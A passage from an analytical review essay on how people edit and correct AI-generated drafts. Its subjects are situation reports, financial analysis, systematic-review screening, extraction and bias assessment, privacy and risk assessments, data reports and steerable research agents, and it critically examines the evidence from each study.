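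These methods are good at finding problems with an interface, but they cannot establish whether analysts who follow the recommendations produce better reports.

### SmartBook: a machine-written first draft

By 2023 language models could also draft the report. Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *SMARTBOOK*, describe an early system that turned news into situation reports, which summarise an unfolding crisis for decision-makers. They tested it mainly on the war in Ukraine. It worked in four steps:

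1. SmartBook divided the news into two-week periods and grouped daily news summaries into events according to the distinctive words they shared. A language model wrote a headline for each event, and SmartBook used the headline to search Google News for more articles.
2. GPT-4 proposed strategic questions about each event, such as the motives behind an attack. SmartBook ran this step several times to get a variety of questions, then removed duplicates.
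3. For each question, one model looked for passages in the articles that seemed to contain an answer. A second model scored the passages, and SmartBook kept the best five.
4. GPT-4 wrote an answer based on those five passages, with citations.

Analysts could choose among three answer lengths, trace each claim to its source and see a rating of the source's political leaning. They could then edit the text. The interface made it easier to inspect the selected sources than to change the selection, whereas some later research agents let users guide the work as it proceeds.

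Any of the first three steps could lose something important. If each independently kept 90% of what mattered, only 73% would reach the model that wrote the answer. An analyst who starts from the finished answer has little indication of what was lost.

Before testing the system, the researchers interviewed ten analysts, all with military experience, about what they wanted from AI. Four wanted substantial control over everything from the choice of sources to the shape of the narrative. The other six preferred a hands-off approach. They said that situation reports follow standard procedures, and compared supervising the AI to reviewing a junior colleague's work. The researchers recruited from their existing networks, so the split is not a reliable guide to what analysts in general want. But it suggests that a single level of control would not suit everyone, even within a fairly uniform group.

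The same ten analysts then tried SmartBook, and eight agreed that its information was accurate and reliable. They checked its sources closely at first, but less as they got used to the system. In an automated test of the citations, the cited passages fully supported only about 69% of the sentences. The software that ran the test makes mistakes too, but the figure is low enough to suggest that the analysts should have kept checking closely.

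### What the analyst kept, deleted and added

Gangi Reddy and colleagues asked an expert analyst to edit 94 randomly chosen summaries until they met professional standards, to see how useful the drafts were. The analyst left 15% of them unchanged. Across all 94, deletions came to 2.3% of the text and insertions to 49.6%. If both figures are shares of the original length, a 1,000-word draft would grow to about 1,470 words, about a third of them written by the analyst.

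The SmartBook analyst mostly added to the drafts, whereas curators at the National Library of Medicine seem to remove more terms than they add when they review machine indexing. The analyst had to produce something a decision-maker could use, and most of the drafts were too thin for that. In a summary about Russia's use of "kamikaze" drones, the analyst explained the name, described the drones' low price and their psychological effect on civilians, and added that Moscow might be running short of long-range missiles. These additions included both facts and conclusions.

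The researchers took the low deletion rate as a sign that SmartBook gave analysts a valuable foundation. That is a fair conclusion about the amount of reusable text, but the rate is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a serious error may take only a word or two to correct. Among the summaries that needed changes, the analyst found that more than half were incomplete, 18.6% contained inaccurate information and 14.6% contained irrelevant material.

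In one such error, a sample summary in the paper appears to name a 15-year-old girl killed in a missile strike on the city of Dnipro as Kyrylo Tymoshenko, who was a senior official in the Ukrainian president's office. The model probably combined a casualty report with the name of the person who gave it. Leaving the name in could discredit the whole report, even though removing it would add very little to a count of deleted text.

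The editing study was also limited to one analyst, who did not write any comparable summaries from scratch. We therefore don't know whether starting from a draft saved time, or whether it led the analyst to overlook subjects missing from the draft.

Evaluators rated SmartBook's output before it was edited. They judged that at least 82% of 125 proposed questions had some strategic value, and that about 93% led to summaries containing useful tactical information. In a separate comparison of 50 summaries, they gave SmartBook 4.17 out of 5 for usefulness. A language model that searched the web scored 3.83, and one that summarised whole articles without picking out relevant passages scored 3.77. SmartBook also scored highest on relevance and coherence.

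Choosing passages before writing therefore seems to have helped. However, the text evaluators were students with experience in language processing, and a student may find a summary informative even if it contains nothing new to a working analyst. Nobody rated the edited summaries against the originals, so the study shows how much the expert changed but not how much the changes improved the summaries.

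### Automated humanitarian reports in 2025

Two years later, Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) adapted the approach for aid organisations in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*. Their system turns source documents into finished reports without human intervention. They tested it on 1,117 documents about 13 events, including floods in Afghanistan and the conflict in Sudan.

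Like SmartBook, it groups related material, generates questions and answers them with citations. It splits documents into short passages before grouping them because a humanitarian report often covers many subjects. It also removes questions that are too political, too vague, too long-term or about the wrong country, and adds an executive summary.

The filter is itself a recommender. The researchers compared its decisions with their own on 200 questions and found 82% precision and 76% recall. It therefore removed about a quarter of the questions they would have kept, and readers of the finished report would not see those questions.

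Three humanitarian experts then assessed 150 of the remaining questions. On average they rated 85% as relevant, 84% as important and 76% as urgent. One expert considered 94.5% of the questions important and another only 67.3%. They assessed mostly different questions, which may explain some of the gap, but their agreement on shared questions was also only fair to moderate. Experts may therefore disagree about whether a system suggests the right questions for a report.

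Citations remained a weak point. Human annotators checked 983 claims and found that the cited passages fully supported 76% of them. In a manual analysis of the citation errors, 3% of citations were classed as hallucinations, meaning the model had made up the content. The team also checked 150 claims from a version of SmartBook running on a newer model and found similar results to those for their own system.

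Five experts, four of them analysts at UNICEF, also compared complete reports from the new system with those from SmartBook and a simpler summariser. All three systems used the same underlying model for this test. The experts rated the new system highly for analytical depth and for combining information from many sources, while SmartBook did well on ease of use. SmartBook's reports were shorter partly because it had discarded many small groups of documents, which held much of the evidence. None of the systems scored particularly well on reliability. Decostanzi and colleagues report that three of four experts ranked the new system first overall.

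That preference is encouraging but far from independent, because the experts had given feedback throughout the new system's design. They did not know which system had produced which report, but they had already examined the new system's components and could probably have recognised its distinctive layout. The researchers also did not ask the experts to correct the reports, so an aid agency cannot learn from the evaluation how much an expert's revision would add.

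### Did fuller financial reports forecast better?

Researchers can check financial analysts' earnings forecasts against the figures companies later publish, but they can rarely check the conclusions of intelligence reports against what later happened. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, used earnings forecasts to study what happened after FactSet, a financial data company, launched an AI tool called Mercury in December 2023. Mercury lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language, searches FactSet's databases and produces charts.

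The researchers could not see who used Mercury, so they compared how reports that cited FactSet as a source changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period. The sample covered 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024. A language model counted the distinct sources, topics and analytical methods in each report.

| Change in reports citing FactSet, relative to other reports | |
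|---|---|
| Information sources | 26% more |
| Topics | 24% more |
| Analytical methods | 21% more |
| Accuracy of earnings forecasts | 0.157 standard deviations lower |

On average, the reports became fuller and were more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement, but their forecasts became less accurate. The study measures accuracy by how much closer a forecast is to the actual figure than the median of recent forecasts for the same company. Accuracy fell by 0.157 standard deviations, equivalent to about a third of the sample's average lead of 0.435 over that median. Investors also seem to have responded less, since abnormal trading around the reports was lower by about a fifth of its usual level.

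Accuracy fell mainly among busy analysts, meaning those who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. For the others, the effect was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. Xue and colleagues conclude that AI made information easier to find but left analysts with more of it to check and reconcile. The reports citing FactSet also came to contain more conflicting signals about future earnings, and those with more conflicting signals tended to have less accurate forecasts.

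This explanation is plausible, and two further tests bear on it. The positive and negative signals in the reports predicted later earnings as accurately after the launch as before, which suggests that the information had not got worse. The researchers also trained a machine-learning model to forecast earnings from those signals, company accounts and other analysts' forecasts, and its accuracy did not fall after the launch. I find this second test less persuasive, because the model could have stayed accurate by relying mostly on the accounts and the other forecasts.

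The larger uncertainty is whether Mercury caused the changes at all. By the end of FactSet's 2024 financial year, its programme for previewing AI products had just over 50 clients, so analysts may have written many of the reports in the "AI" group without Mercury. Xue and colleagues argue that such misclassification would make their estimates too small. That is true if it only adds noise, but the share of reports citing FactSet roughly doubled over the period, so something else may also have changed among the analysts who cited it. Reports citing rival data suppliers showed no similar changes, which makes an industry-wide trend an unlikely explanation.

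Fuller reports were therefore not more accurate in this setting, and for busy analysts they were probably less accurate. Xue and colleagues recommend tools that rank and reconcile conflicting evidence instead of returning more of it, and closer review when workloads are high. The reports contain only the material analysts kept, so the data cannot show how much analysts would gain from rejecting more of what the AI finds.

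## Systematic reviews: correcting machine suggestions about medical studies

In a systematic review, reviewers gather all the studies on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and draw a conclusion using methods they set out in advance. They search databases, decide which studies to include, extract data from each one and judge how much flaws in its design could have biased the result. Two people usually do most of this work independently, then settle their differences. Software can now suggest an answer at each step after the search, but if poor subject indexing keeps a study out of the search results, there will be no suggestion about it for reviewers to correct.

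Unlike a list of index terms, the form that reviewers fill in has fixed boxes, so they can see when the software has left one empty.

The standard form for assessing bias comes from Cochrane. Its first version covers six sources of bias and asks, for example, whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and whether patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment. For each source, the reviewer rates the risk as low, high or unclear and records the passage that supports the rating. The form takes an experienced reviewer about 20 minutes per study, and reviewers often disagree. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* cites estimates of agreement between human reviewers that range from 16% to 81%.

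### How RobotReviewer judged a trial

The best-studied tool for this task is RobotReviewer, a free program that predates modern language models. Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace (2015), in *RobotReviewer*, trained it on 12,808 reports of clinical trials that Cochrane reviewers had already assessed. Cochrane reviewers often quote the sentence behind a rating, so the developers could find that sentence in the original report automatically and label it as relevant. For a new report, the program worked in three steps:

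1. It split the text into sentences and scored each one on how much it resembled the sentences reviewers had quoted for that type of bias.
2. It counted the words in the high-scoring sentences separately from the same words elsewhere in the report. "Computer" in a sentence about randomisation suggests that a computer generated the random sequence, which is good practice. Elsewhere in the report the word means little.
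3. It added up a learned weight for every word, and the sign of the total decided between "low risk" and "high or unclear risk".

The highlighted sentences therefore did affect the judgement, although the rest of the report counted too.

Marshall and colleagues tested RobotReviewer on trials that had appeared in more than one Cochrane review. The program's judgement matched a review's judgement 71.0% of the time, while a second, independent review's judgement matched the first's 78.3% of the time. The program compared better with human reviewers at selecting passages. Twenty experienced reviewers, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 60.4% of the program's best passages as highly relevant, against 56.5% of those that Cochrane reviewers had quoted. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

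A later version, which added a neural network, covered only the four types of bias that a reader can judge from the article without calculation. It showed the article on the left of the screen, with the supporting sentences highlighted, and the ratings on the right. Reviewers could change a rating and edit, delete or replace the highlights. They could not separate "high" from "unclear" ratings, and six of the 41 people who tried the tool asked for that option.

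Those 41 people took part in a user study by Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*. Each assessed four articles, two with suggestions and two without. They kept 301 of the 328 suggested ratings. They changed the highlights more often, leaving 62% as they were, editing 35% and replacing the rest.

The average time per article fell from 824 to 755 seconds, or about 8%. The researchers estimated a 25% reduction, using a model that compares each person's times proportionally to give less weight to a few very slow assessments. The study did not check whether the ratings were right, so it did not test one participant's worry that highlights might distract reviewers from reading the rest of the paper.

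### The randomised trial in working reviews

In *A randomised trial of integrated machine-learning for systematic review 'Risk of bias'*, Arno, Wallace and colleagues set out a plan to test accuracy among reviewers doing their normal work. The results appeared in *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022). Fifteen review teams joined and seven finished, contributing 145 studies between 2018 and 2020. None of the reviewers had used RobotReviewer before.

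Two reviewers assessed each study. One, chosen at random, received a form that RobotReviewer had already filled in, and the other received a blank form. Neither knew which form they would get until they started. The plan was for a third reviewer, who did not know which colleague had received help, to then settle the final judgement. Because each study was assessed both with and without help, an unusually difficult study could not disadvantage only one condition.

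Reviewers were accurate 88.8% of the time with the form pre-filled by RobotReviewer and 90.2% of the time with the blank form. Accuracy was therefore 1.4 percentage points lower with RobotReviewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.3 points lower to 6.5 points higher. The trial's conclusion was that assisted assessments were "noninferior".

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new method can be and still be acceptable. They then check that the pessimistic end of the confidence interval stays within that margin. Here the pessimistic end was 9.3 points, so by the usual rule the margin must have been wider. The result makes a large loss of accuracy unlikely, but it is compatible with reviewers making up to nine fewer correct assessments per hundred when they use RobotReviewer. It does not show that the two methods are equally accurate or that the software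 helps.

People usually accept a margin like this in exchange for another benefit, which here would have been saving time. RobotReviewer saved an estimated 1.4 minutes per assessment, but the interval ran from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost. The trial therefore gave reviewers some reassurance about using the tool, but it didn't give them a firm reason to adopt it.

It is also hard to tell how much the reviewers' corrections contributed. If 71% of the suggestions had been right, as in 2015, and reviewers had changed only one in twelve, as in the user study, their accuracy would have been below 80%, but it was nearly 89%. The newer software was probably better, and reviewers in the trial may have corrected more. But unassisted reviewers also scored about 12 points higher than in the 2015 comparison, which suggests that much of the rise came from a different standard for judging accuracy.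 A colleague who settles differences within one team will agree with its members more often than a separate team would.

### Language models that extract data

RobotReviewer needed thousands of labelled trials to learn how to fill in one form. Language models can fill in a new form from written instructions, and most research since 2023 has used them instead.

The largest controlled comparison concerns data extraction, which means copying details such as patient numbers and outcomes from each study into a table. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran two processes side by side in six ongoing reviews. Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person checked it in one process, while people did everything in the other. Adjudicators then judged 9,341 items from 63 studies without knowing which process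 had produced each item.

| | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of the data found (sensitivity) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted data that was right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. This is much better evidence for assistance than the evidence for RobotReviewer. The Claude versions used, 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, so a current model would probably give the checker a better draft.

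Missing data was the most common fault in both processes. Almost everything on the final forms was right, but more than a tenth of what should have been there was missing. Seeing an empty box evidently isn't enough to make people find the missing number, perhaps because "not reported" is so often the correct entry. The person checking has to search the article again to know whether it is.

The two processes gave matching answers for only 77.2% of items. If all the percentages refer to the same items, both processes must have been right on at least 80% of them, so the adjudicators sometimes accepted two different answers. Counting every disagreement as an error would therefore understate the accuracy of either process.

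Gartlehner and colleagues' main results do not include Claude's accuracy before anyone checked its output. Studies of other tools give some idea of how accurate a model is alone, and their results vary widely. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues compared data extracted by ChatGPT and Elicit, a research assistant, with data extracted by two people. Precision, recall and F1 were all between 88.8% and 92.2%, but the tools invented seven entries, or 4% of the data. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a 2026 case study in health economics, reports an average accuracy of 73% for AI-assisted extraction. A quarter of the extracted cost figures were wrong, and the data extracted from every study contained at least one error.

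Helms Andersen's team proposes that one person and one AI tool each extract the data separately, and that a second person then compare the results. This would lose some of the time savings, because someone still has to do a full extraction by hand. But that person would not be working from the machine's draft, so they would have a fair chance of finding what it missed. The team did not test this arrangement, only the tools on their own.

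### Language models that screen studies

Screening matters more than extraction in one respect, because a study that reviewers wrongly exclude contributes nothing to the review. Screening also has more time to save, since reviewers may have thousands of titles and abstracts to read.

*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes LEADS, a language model trained on material from more than 21,000 systematic reviews. In a test, 16 clinicians and researchers chose 10 studies from 30 candidates for each review topic. On a random half of their topics, they saw the candidates in LEADS's ranked order, with its assessment of each study against each inclusion criterion and an explanation. With LEADS, they found 81% of the relevant studies, compared with 78% without it, and took about a fifth less time. In a separate extraction task, accuracy was 80% without LEADS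 and 85% with it.

The screening result shows that experts can use such suggestions quickly without doing worse, at least on a small set. Real screening is harder because reviewers aren't told how many studies to pick, and although anyone can look through 30 abstracts, a reviewer with a ranked list of 3,000 may stop well before the end.

*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports a 71% relative improvement in recall in a similar test of a system called TrialMind. Only two people took part, so the much smaller gain with LEADS is the better guide.

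*TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 15 language-model screeners that, working alone, found an average of 81% of relevant studies (confidence interval 62% to 92%). It also cites individual studies in which models found 96% to 100% while cutting the workload by 40% to 83%. The models and instructions differed so much that the average is a poor guide to any one tool, and a review team can't assume that its own setup will be among the good ones.

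Reviewers can also screen studies first and then use the model to check their decisions. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), models flagged studies that people had wrongly excluded. Because people screen first, the model can add studies to the selection but cannot discourage anyone from looking. Kunar's experiments with mammograms also supported letting people search first. However, this approach saves no screening time, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how much it improves reviews.

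### Language models that judge bias

Language models have agreed with people least when judging bias. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a 2026 review, summarises three comparisons using Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. ChatGPT-4 scored 0.16 against Cochrane authors on 157 trials. Its successor, ChatGPT-4o, scored 0.24 on 100 trials from leading journals and 0.43 on 61 trials in newborns. These models are old, and newer ones may do considerably better.

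Low agreement between a model and human reviewers does not show which side was wrong. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers agreed on their ratings of 46 trials, but those ratings differed significantly from Cochrane's. A model that matched one set of ratings perfectly would therefore have scored badly against the other.

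*ROBoto2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025) presents a web platform where a language model finds passages in an article and proposes answers to Cochrane's newer bias form, which a person then reviews and can correct. But recent studies of bias judgements have mostly tested models alone, so RobotReviewer's trial remains the main evidence on what happens when reviewers start from a machine's rating.

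Put side by side, the headline results never include all three figures that a fair test needs:

| Task and tool | Model alone | Person alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, RobotReviewer (2015) | 71.0% | 78.3% | – |
| Bias, RobotReviewer (2022 trial) | – | 90.2% | 88.8% |
| Extraction, Claude | – | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Extraction, LEADS | – | 80% | 85% |
| Screening (recall), LEADS | – | 78% | 81% |

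### What Cochrane and its partners ask of reviewers

Cochrane has formed a joint AI group with three other organisations that set standards for systematic reviews: the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. In its position statement (Flemyng, 2025), the group supports the aims of RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible AI use in this field.

Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, summarises the position in four expectations. Reviewers remain responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI. They must be able to show that AI will not compromise the review's rigour, must report how they used it, and must keep human oversight. Flemyng describes oversight as a conscious, justified decision to use the tool, and a team that meets the other three expectations also meets this one. So the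 guidance does not require a person to approve every suggestion.

Reviewers who use language models can safeguard their review by verifying the output, which according to Cochrane typically means that a person reads all of it and amends it where necessary. Alternatively, they can validate the tool by measuring its performance within their own review, then rely on it if it does well enough.

Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* interprets RAISE as saying that language models should only supplement human judgements of bias and should not combine results across studies. Nested Knowledge sells review software and warns that this is its own reading, but its caution about bias fits the evidence, because assistance has a better record in extraction than in judging bias.

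The extraction results mostly support verification. Gartlehner's checkers produced slightly better data than people working alone, but they still missed a tenth of it. Reviewers can catch a wrong number by reading all of the model's output, but to find a missing one they have to go back to the source. Guidance that told them to search the article whenever the model left a box empty would directly address the most common error.

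Fully verifying a model's screening decisions means reading every abstract, which gives up most of the work the model would save. Validating the model first is more attractive, but it takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a model finds at least 95% of relevant studies, a team must test it on at least 59 relevant studies, even if it misses none, because a model that finds exactly 95% would get through 59 without a miss about one time in twenty. If 2% of abstracts are relevant, people would have to screen roughly 3,000 by hand to find those 59. This is feasible for a large review, but a small one may not have that many relevant studies.

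Pooling results across reviews would help, and Cochrane has started to do so. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* is the protocol for a study that tests AI tools on screening and extraction within Cochrane reviews. The first two tools, chosen from 48, are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. According to Cochrane slides published by the National Academies, the study will compare people alone, people with AI, and full automation, which would fill the gaps in the table above. Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026.

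There is no agreed standard for "good enough", so the CESAR team set its own. It drops a tool if the tool's measured performance falls below a minimum, or if even the optimistic end of its confidence interval falls below a higher target. This is more lenient than RobotReviewer's trial, where the pessimistic end had to pass. A screening tool that found 18 of 20 relevant studies (90%) would stay in, although the target is 95%. The rule is reasonable for deciding which tools to keep testing, but staying in the study would not by itself show that a tool is safe to rely on.

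For extraction the thresholds are strict, as Gartlehner's results illustrate:

| | CESAR minimum | CESAR target | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data found | 92% | 97% | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | no more than 3% | no more than 2% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Both processes would have missed CESAR's threshold for the share of data found, and people working alone would have missed it by more. The comparison is rough, because the two projects may define errors differently. But if the definitions are close, CESAR could reject a tool that leaves a review with better data than the usual human process would. The direct comparison with people in the same reviews will therefore be more informative than the thresholds.

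## Risk assessments and research reports that users can change

People who assess the risks of a new product have no complete list of those risks to check their work against, unlike systematic reviewers, who know in advance which fields they have to fill in. Writers of most research reports also lack such a list. Language models can now propose the contents of risk assessments and research reports, and several recent tools let the user keep, remove or add parts. Researchers mostly evaluate these tools by asking people to rate the results, so it matters who gave the ratings and whether they saw the report before or after the user edited it.

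### Privacy risks: AI suggestions against a template

A privacy impact assessment is a structured report on how a product could harm people's privacy and what its makers could do about it. *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps product staff without privacy training write one. The user describes a planned AI product, lists ways people might use or misuse it, picks the most important risks and proposes remedies. The user can ask GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, for suggestions. When asked for risks, the model writes one example for each of 12 types, such as surveillance or unwanted disclosure.

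A suggested risk enters the assessment only after the user has rated its relevance and severity. For remedies, the model generates only questions, such as how people could limit or delete the data that the product collects. Lee and colleagues built in this extra work so that users would think before accepting anything.

The study of Privy had 24 participants, all of whom develop AI products. Twelve used the version with AI suggestions, and the other 12 used a Google Doc with the same steps, definitions of the 12 risk types and some fixed questions about remedies. Each participant had 40 minutes to choose three risks and plan remedies for one of two product ideas, either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social media feature that picks the audience for a post. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results without knowing which version had produced them. Their scale ran from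 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"), with 3 meaning "slightly disagree" and 4 "slightly agree".

| Statement the experts rated | Template | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 4.06 | 5.09 |
| The risk could do significant harm | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 3.35 | 4.37 |
| The plan is tailored to the product | 3.46 | 4.96 |
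| The plan is practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

The AI group scored about a point higher on most of these questions and 1.5 points higher on how well the plan suited the product. But the practitioners in both groups found their version about equally useful, and their usability scores were 76.0 and 75.6 out of 100. Nobody had tried both versions, so they couldn't compare them. Still, a company that asked only its own staff would have concluded that the suggestions made no difference.

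The experiment measures the value of having suggestions but doesn't isolate the value of editing them, because people in both groups could change whatever they liked. Someone could call up all 12 suggested risks and keep only three. But the experts rated only the finished assessments, so we don't know whether the risks people kept were better than the ones they rejected, or whether their edits improved the model's wording. Lee and colleagues could have found out by asking the same experts to rate the raw suggestions.

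The ratings also give little information about omissions. The experts came closest to judging omissions when they answered whether they could imagine producing a similar assessment themselves.

In the interviews, one participant said they could recognise a risk such as surveillance when they saw it but would not have thought of it unprompted. Another read the suggested misuses of the audience feature and thought of a new one, in which a user excludes one group from a post and forgets that other people can pass it on. Some participants worried that suggestions could also discourage users from adding their own ideas. One participant wrote down ideas before looking at the model's questions, and proposed that the tool hide the questions until the user had written something.

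Another participant, a developer, said that developers would not pass such reports on to their managers, for fear of getting into trouble over risks they had missed. A product team may well have a motive to delete a genuine risk, a problem that indexers and systematic reviewers rarely face. An indexer, for example, has no motive to hide a correct subject term. A company that lets teams edit their own risk assessments should probably keep a record of the suggestions they removed.

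### Why people reject a past incident

RiskLens (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) recommends past incidents that could hold lessons for a new product. It compares the product with a collection of 2,034 incidents involving AI and similar technology. Its original version scored each incident on eight features, including the technology, the field of use and the type of user, and on how similar its description was to the product's. RiskLens shows the five highest-scoring incidents. A language model then writes a scenario in which something similar happens with the new product and suggests safeguards. The user can adjust the ratings of how likely, harmful and urgent each risk is.

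The 21 participants were graduate students and researchers who knew AI well. Each chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. They then explored the recommended incidents and revised their diagrams. One person, who had started with technical risks, added ethics and governance. Another turned a plain list of risks into a procedure for imagining scenarios, ranking them and planning responses. A third, who had first rated risks by gut feeling, used the incident reports to justify the ratings and found the result more defensible. A more defensible rating is not necessarily more accurate, because a collection of 2,000 incidents will contain support for almost any level of concern.

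Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales, which included completeness, clarity and confidence. But the study had no control group, and nobody else rated the plans. During sessions of up to two hours, participants also thought aloud about the subject, answered a chatbot's follow-up questions and attempted the task a second time. Any of these could have improved a plan or raised the participant's opinion of it. Tang and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the changes to the recommender alone. A comparison group that spent the same time searching an ordinary incident database would have helped separate these influences.

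The participants' reasons for doubting a recommendation are more informative than their ratings. One pointed out that an incident about missing consent does not apply to a company whose users have already given informed consent. Others noted that laws differ between countries, or that a generated scenario seemed disconnected from its source incident. Tang and colleagues turned comments like these into 13 new features, including existing safeguards, country and vulnerable groups, then retrained the system. When a user deletes an incident without comment, the developers learn only that one person didn't want it, but an explanation may help them improve the list for later users.

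The evidence that the list improved is weak. The researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, compare RiskLens's recommendations with those of a simple search for similar text. GPT-4o picked the original version of RiskLens in 86.2% of comparisons and the retrained version in 91.4%. But the researchers had also rewritten the judging criteria to include the participants' concerns, so the two figures come from different tests.

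GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores that RiskLens was trained to predict. The participants decided what the system should compare, but these scores determined how much each feature counted. Country, which several participants had stressed, was 19th out of 21 features by weight. A separate feature for regulations was 12th and may have accounted for some of country's effect. Even so, adding a user's concern to a recommender does not guarantee that it will affect the ranking much.

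### Users of ReSpark added and deleted late

Privy and RiskLens offer material for a report that the user still has to write. ReSpark produces the report itself, with charts and text. It starts from an older report on a similar topic and splits it into segments that each answer one question about the data. It then adapts each question to the new data, writes and runs the code for a chart, and describes the result. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ReSpark on public datasets.

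In the researchers' example, an analyst has data on crime in Los Angeles from 2020 to 2023 and picks a report on crime in Chicago as the template. Most of the report's questions apply to the new data with small changes. ReSpark marks a question about murders since 2000 as impossible because the Los Angeles data start in 2020, and the analyst deletes it. The analyst then notices that the report has not used the times of the crimes and adds a segment about them.

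Twelve people tried ReSpark for about 35 minutes each. All added or deleted segments, typically late in the session. They reworded the questions throughout, usually because the draft had given them a more specific idea of what they wanted. One participant said that the older report gave them a starting point, and that they added segments by hand only later, once they had a clear aim.

This suggests that a form asking for all of a user's preferences at the start is premature, since people may not know what is missing until they see a draft. At the beginning, it may be more useful to let them change the question. Users need controls for adding and deleting items until the end, and a late change should not force them to regenerate the whole report.

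The timing of the edits is weaker evidence than it seems, because the task partly determined it. The instructions told participants to choose an older report, generate a complete new one and then modify it, and nobody could delete a segment before it was generated. People who edit late have also spent half an hour with the subjects the system selected, and may no longer think of subjects it left out.

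ReSpark may help with this by showing how often the report has used each column of the data. One participant used the counts to find neglected columns and add segments about them, but the counts can only reveal gaps within the dataset, so they don't help an analyst who needs different data.

Tian and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare ReSpark's reports with GPT-4o's reports on the same data. ReSpark's scored higher overall, especially for logical order, although some readers thought they covered too little. One report listed an age group as having the highest cholesterol, although its own chart showed that group second. An editor could have corrected this mistake and filled some of the gaps, but the researchers deliberately used unedited reports to test the software without human help. Their two studies therefore show that people edit ReSpark's reports and that readers like the unedited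 ones, but not whether editing improves them.

### Redirecting a research agent while it works

A deep research agent is a program that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report, often over five to 30 minutes. With most such agents, the user types a question and waits. The user can correct the finished text, but cannot redirect the search if it goes wrong early on.

*InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the alternative with an invented headhunter who wants to find Chinese founders in one intake of Y Combinator, a start-up programme. The agent finds five through unsystematic searches. The headhunter checks where one name came from, stops the agent and tells it to look for a complete list of the companies first. Later the agent makes up company names and tries to open pages for them. The headhunter stops it again and tells it to follow the list.

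Deleting false names from the finished report would have raised its precision. Telling the agent to start from a complete list improves recall much more, because the agent can then find founders whom the headhunter would never have thought to add. In the recall formula, this kind of intervention raises *r*, the share of good items that the machine finds, whereas ordinary editing can only change the list after the machine has produced it.

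InterDeepResearch and a similar system, Deep Cognition, which Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) present in *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1*, let users intervene at several points:

| | Deep Cognition | InterDeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agent asks questions to narrow a vague request | The user can add requirements during the work |
| Sources | The user can favour certain searches and name pages to read | The user can trace a claim to its source and quote earlier findings in a new instruction |
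| Direction | The user can pause the agent and redirect it | The user can stop the agent and redirect it |
| Final text | The user can edit the report directly | The user can send further instructions |

Fifteen frequent users of research agents tried InterDeepResearch. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it an average of 4.40 for flexible steering and 4.47 for satisfaction with the results. They tried no other system during the study, so these scores cannot show that steering improved the reports. The agent also did about as well as leading systems on two standard sets of search problems, but Pan and colleagues ran those tests without any user intervention.

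Some participants wanted finer control over what the agent had already gathered. One asked to delete particular material, and another wanted to edit it directly. Without such controls, a user who distrusts a source can tell the agent to ignore it but cannot remove it. A third participant was confident that the report was true because they had come to trust the agent while working with it. Such confidence needs checking, since the analysts who tried SmartBook also checked its sources less as they got used to it.

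### What steering added in Deep Cognition

Ye and colleagues compared reports with and without steering. Thirteen graduate students each spent up to 30 minutes using Deep Cognition to research a question of their own. Each also put the same question to three commercial agents, of which Google's Gemini Deep Research did best. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Deep Cognition, no interaction | Deep Cognition, steered | Gemini |
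|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 2.23 | 4.38 | 4.31 |
| Up-to-date content | 2.54 | 4.54 | 4.38 |
| Coverage | 2.42 | 4.00 | 4.46 |
| Depth | 2.23 | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 2.88 | 3.77 | 4.62 |
| Helpfulness | 2.81 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Average | 2.52 | 4.10 | 4.29 |

Steering seems to have turned a poor report into a good one, but on average the steered report was no better than the one Gemini produced from the question alone. The students also knew which report they had worked on, and people may rate a report more generously if they helped shape it.

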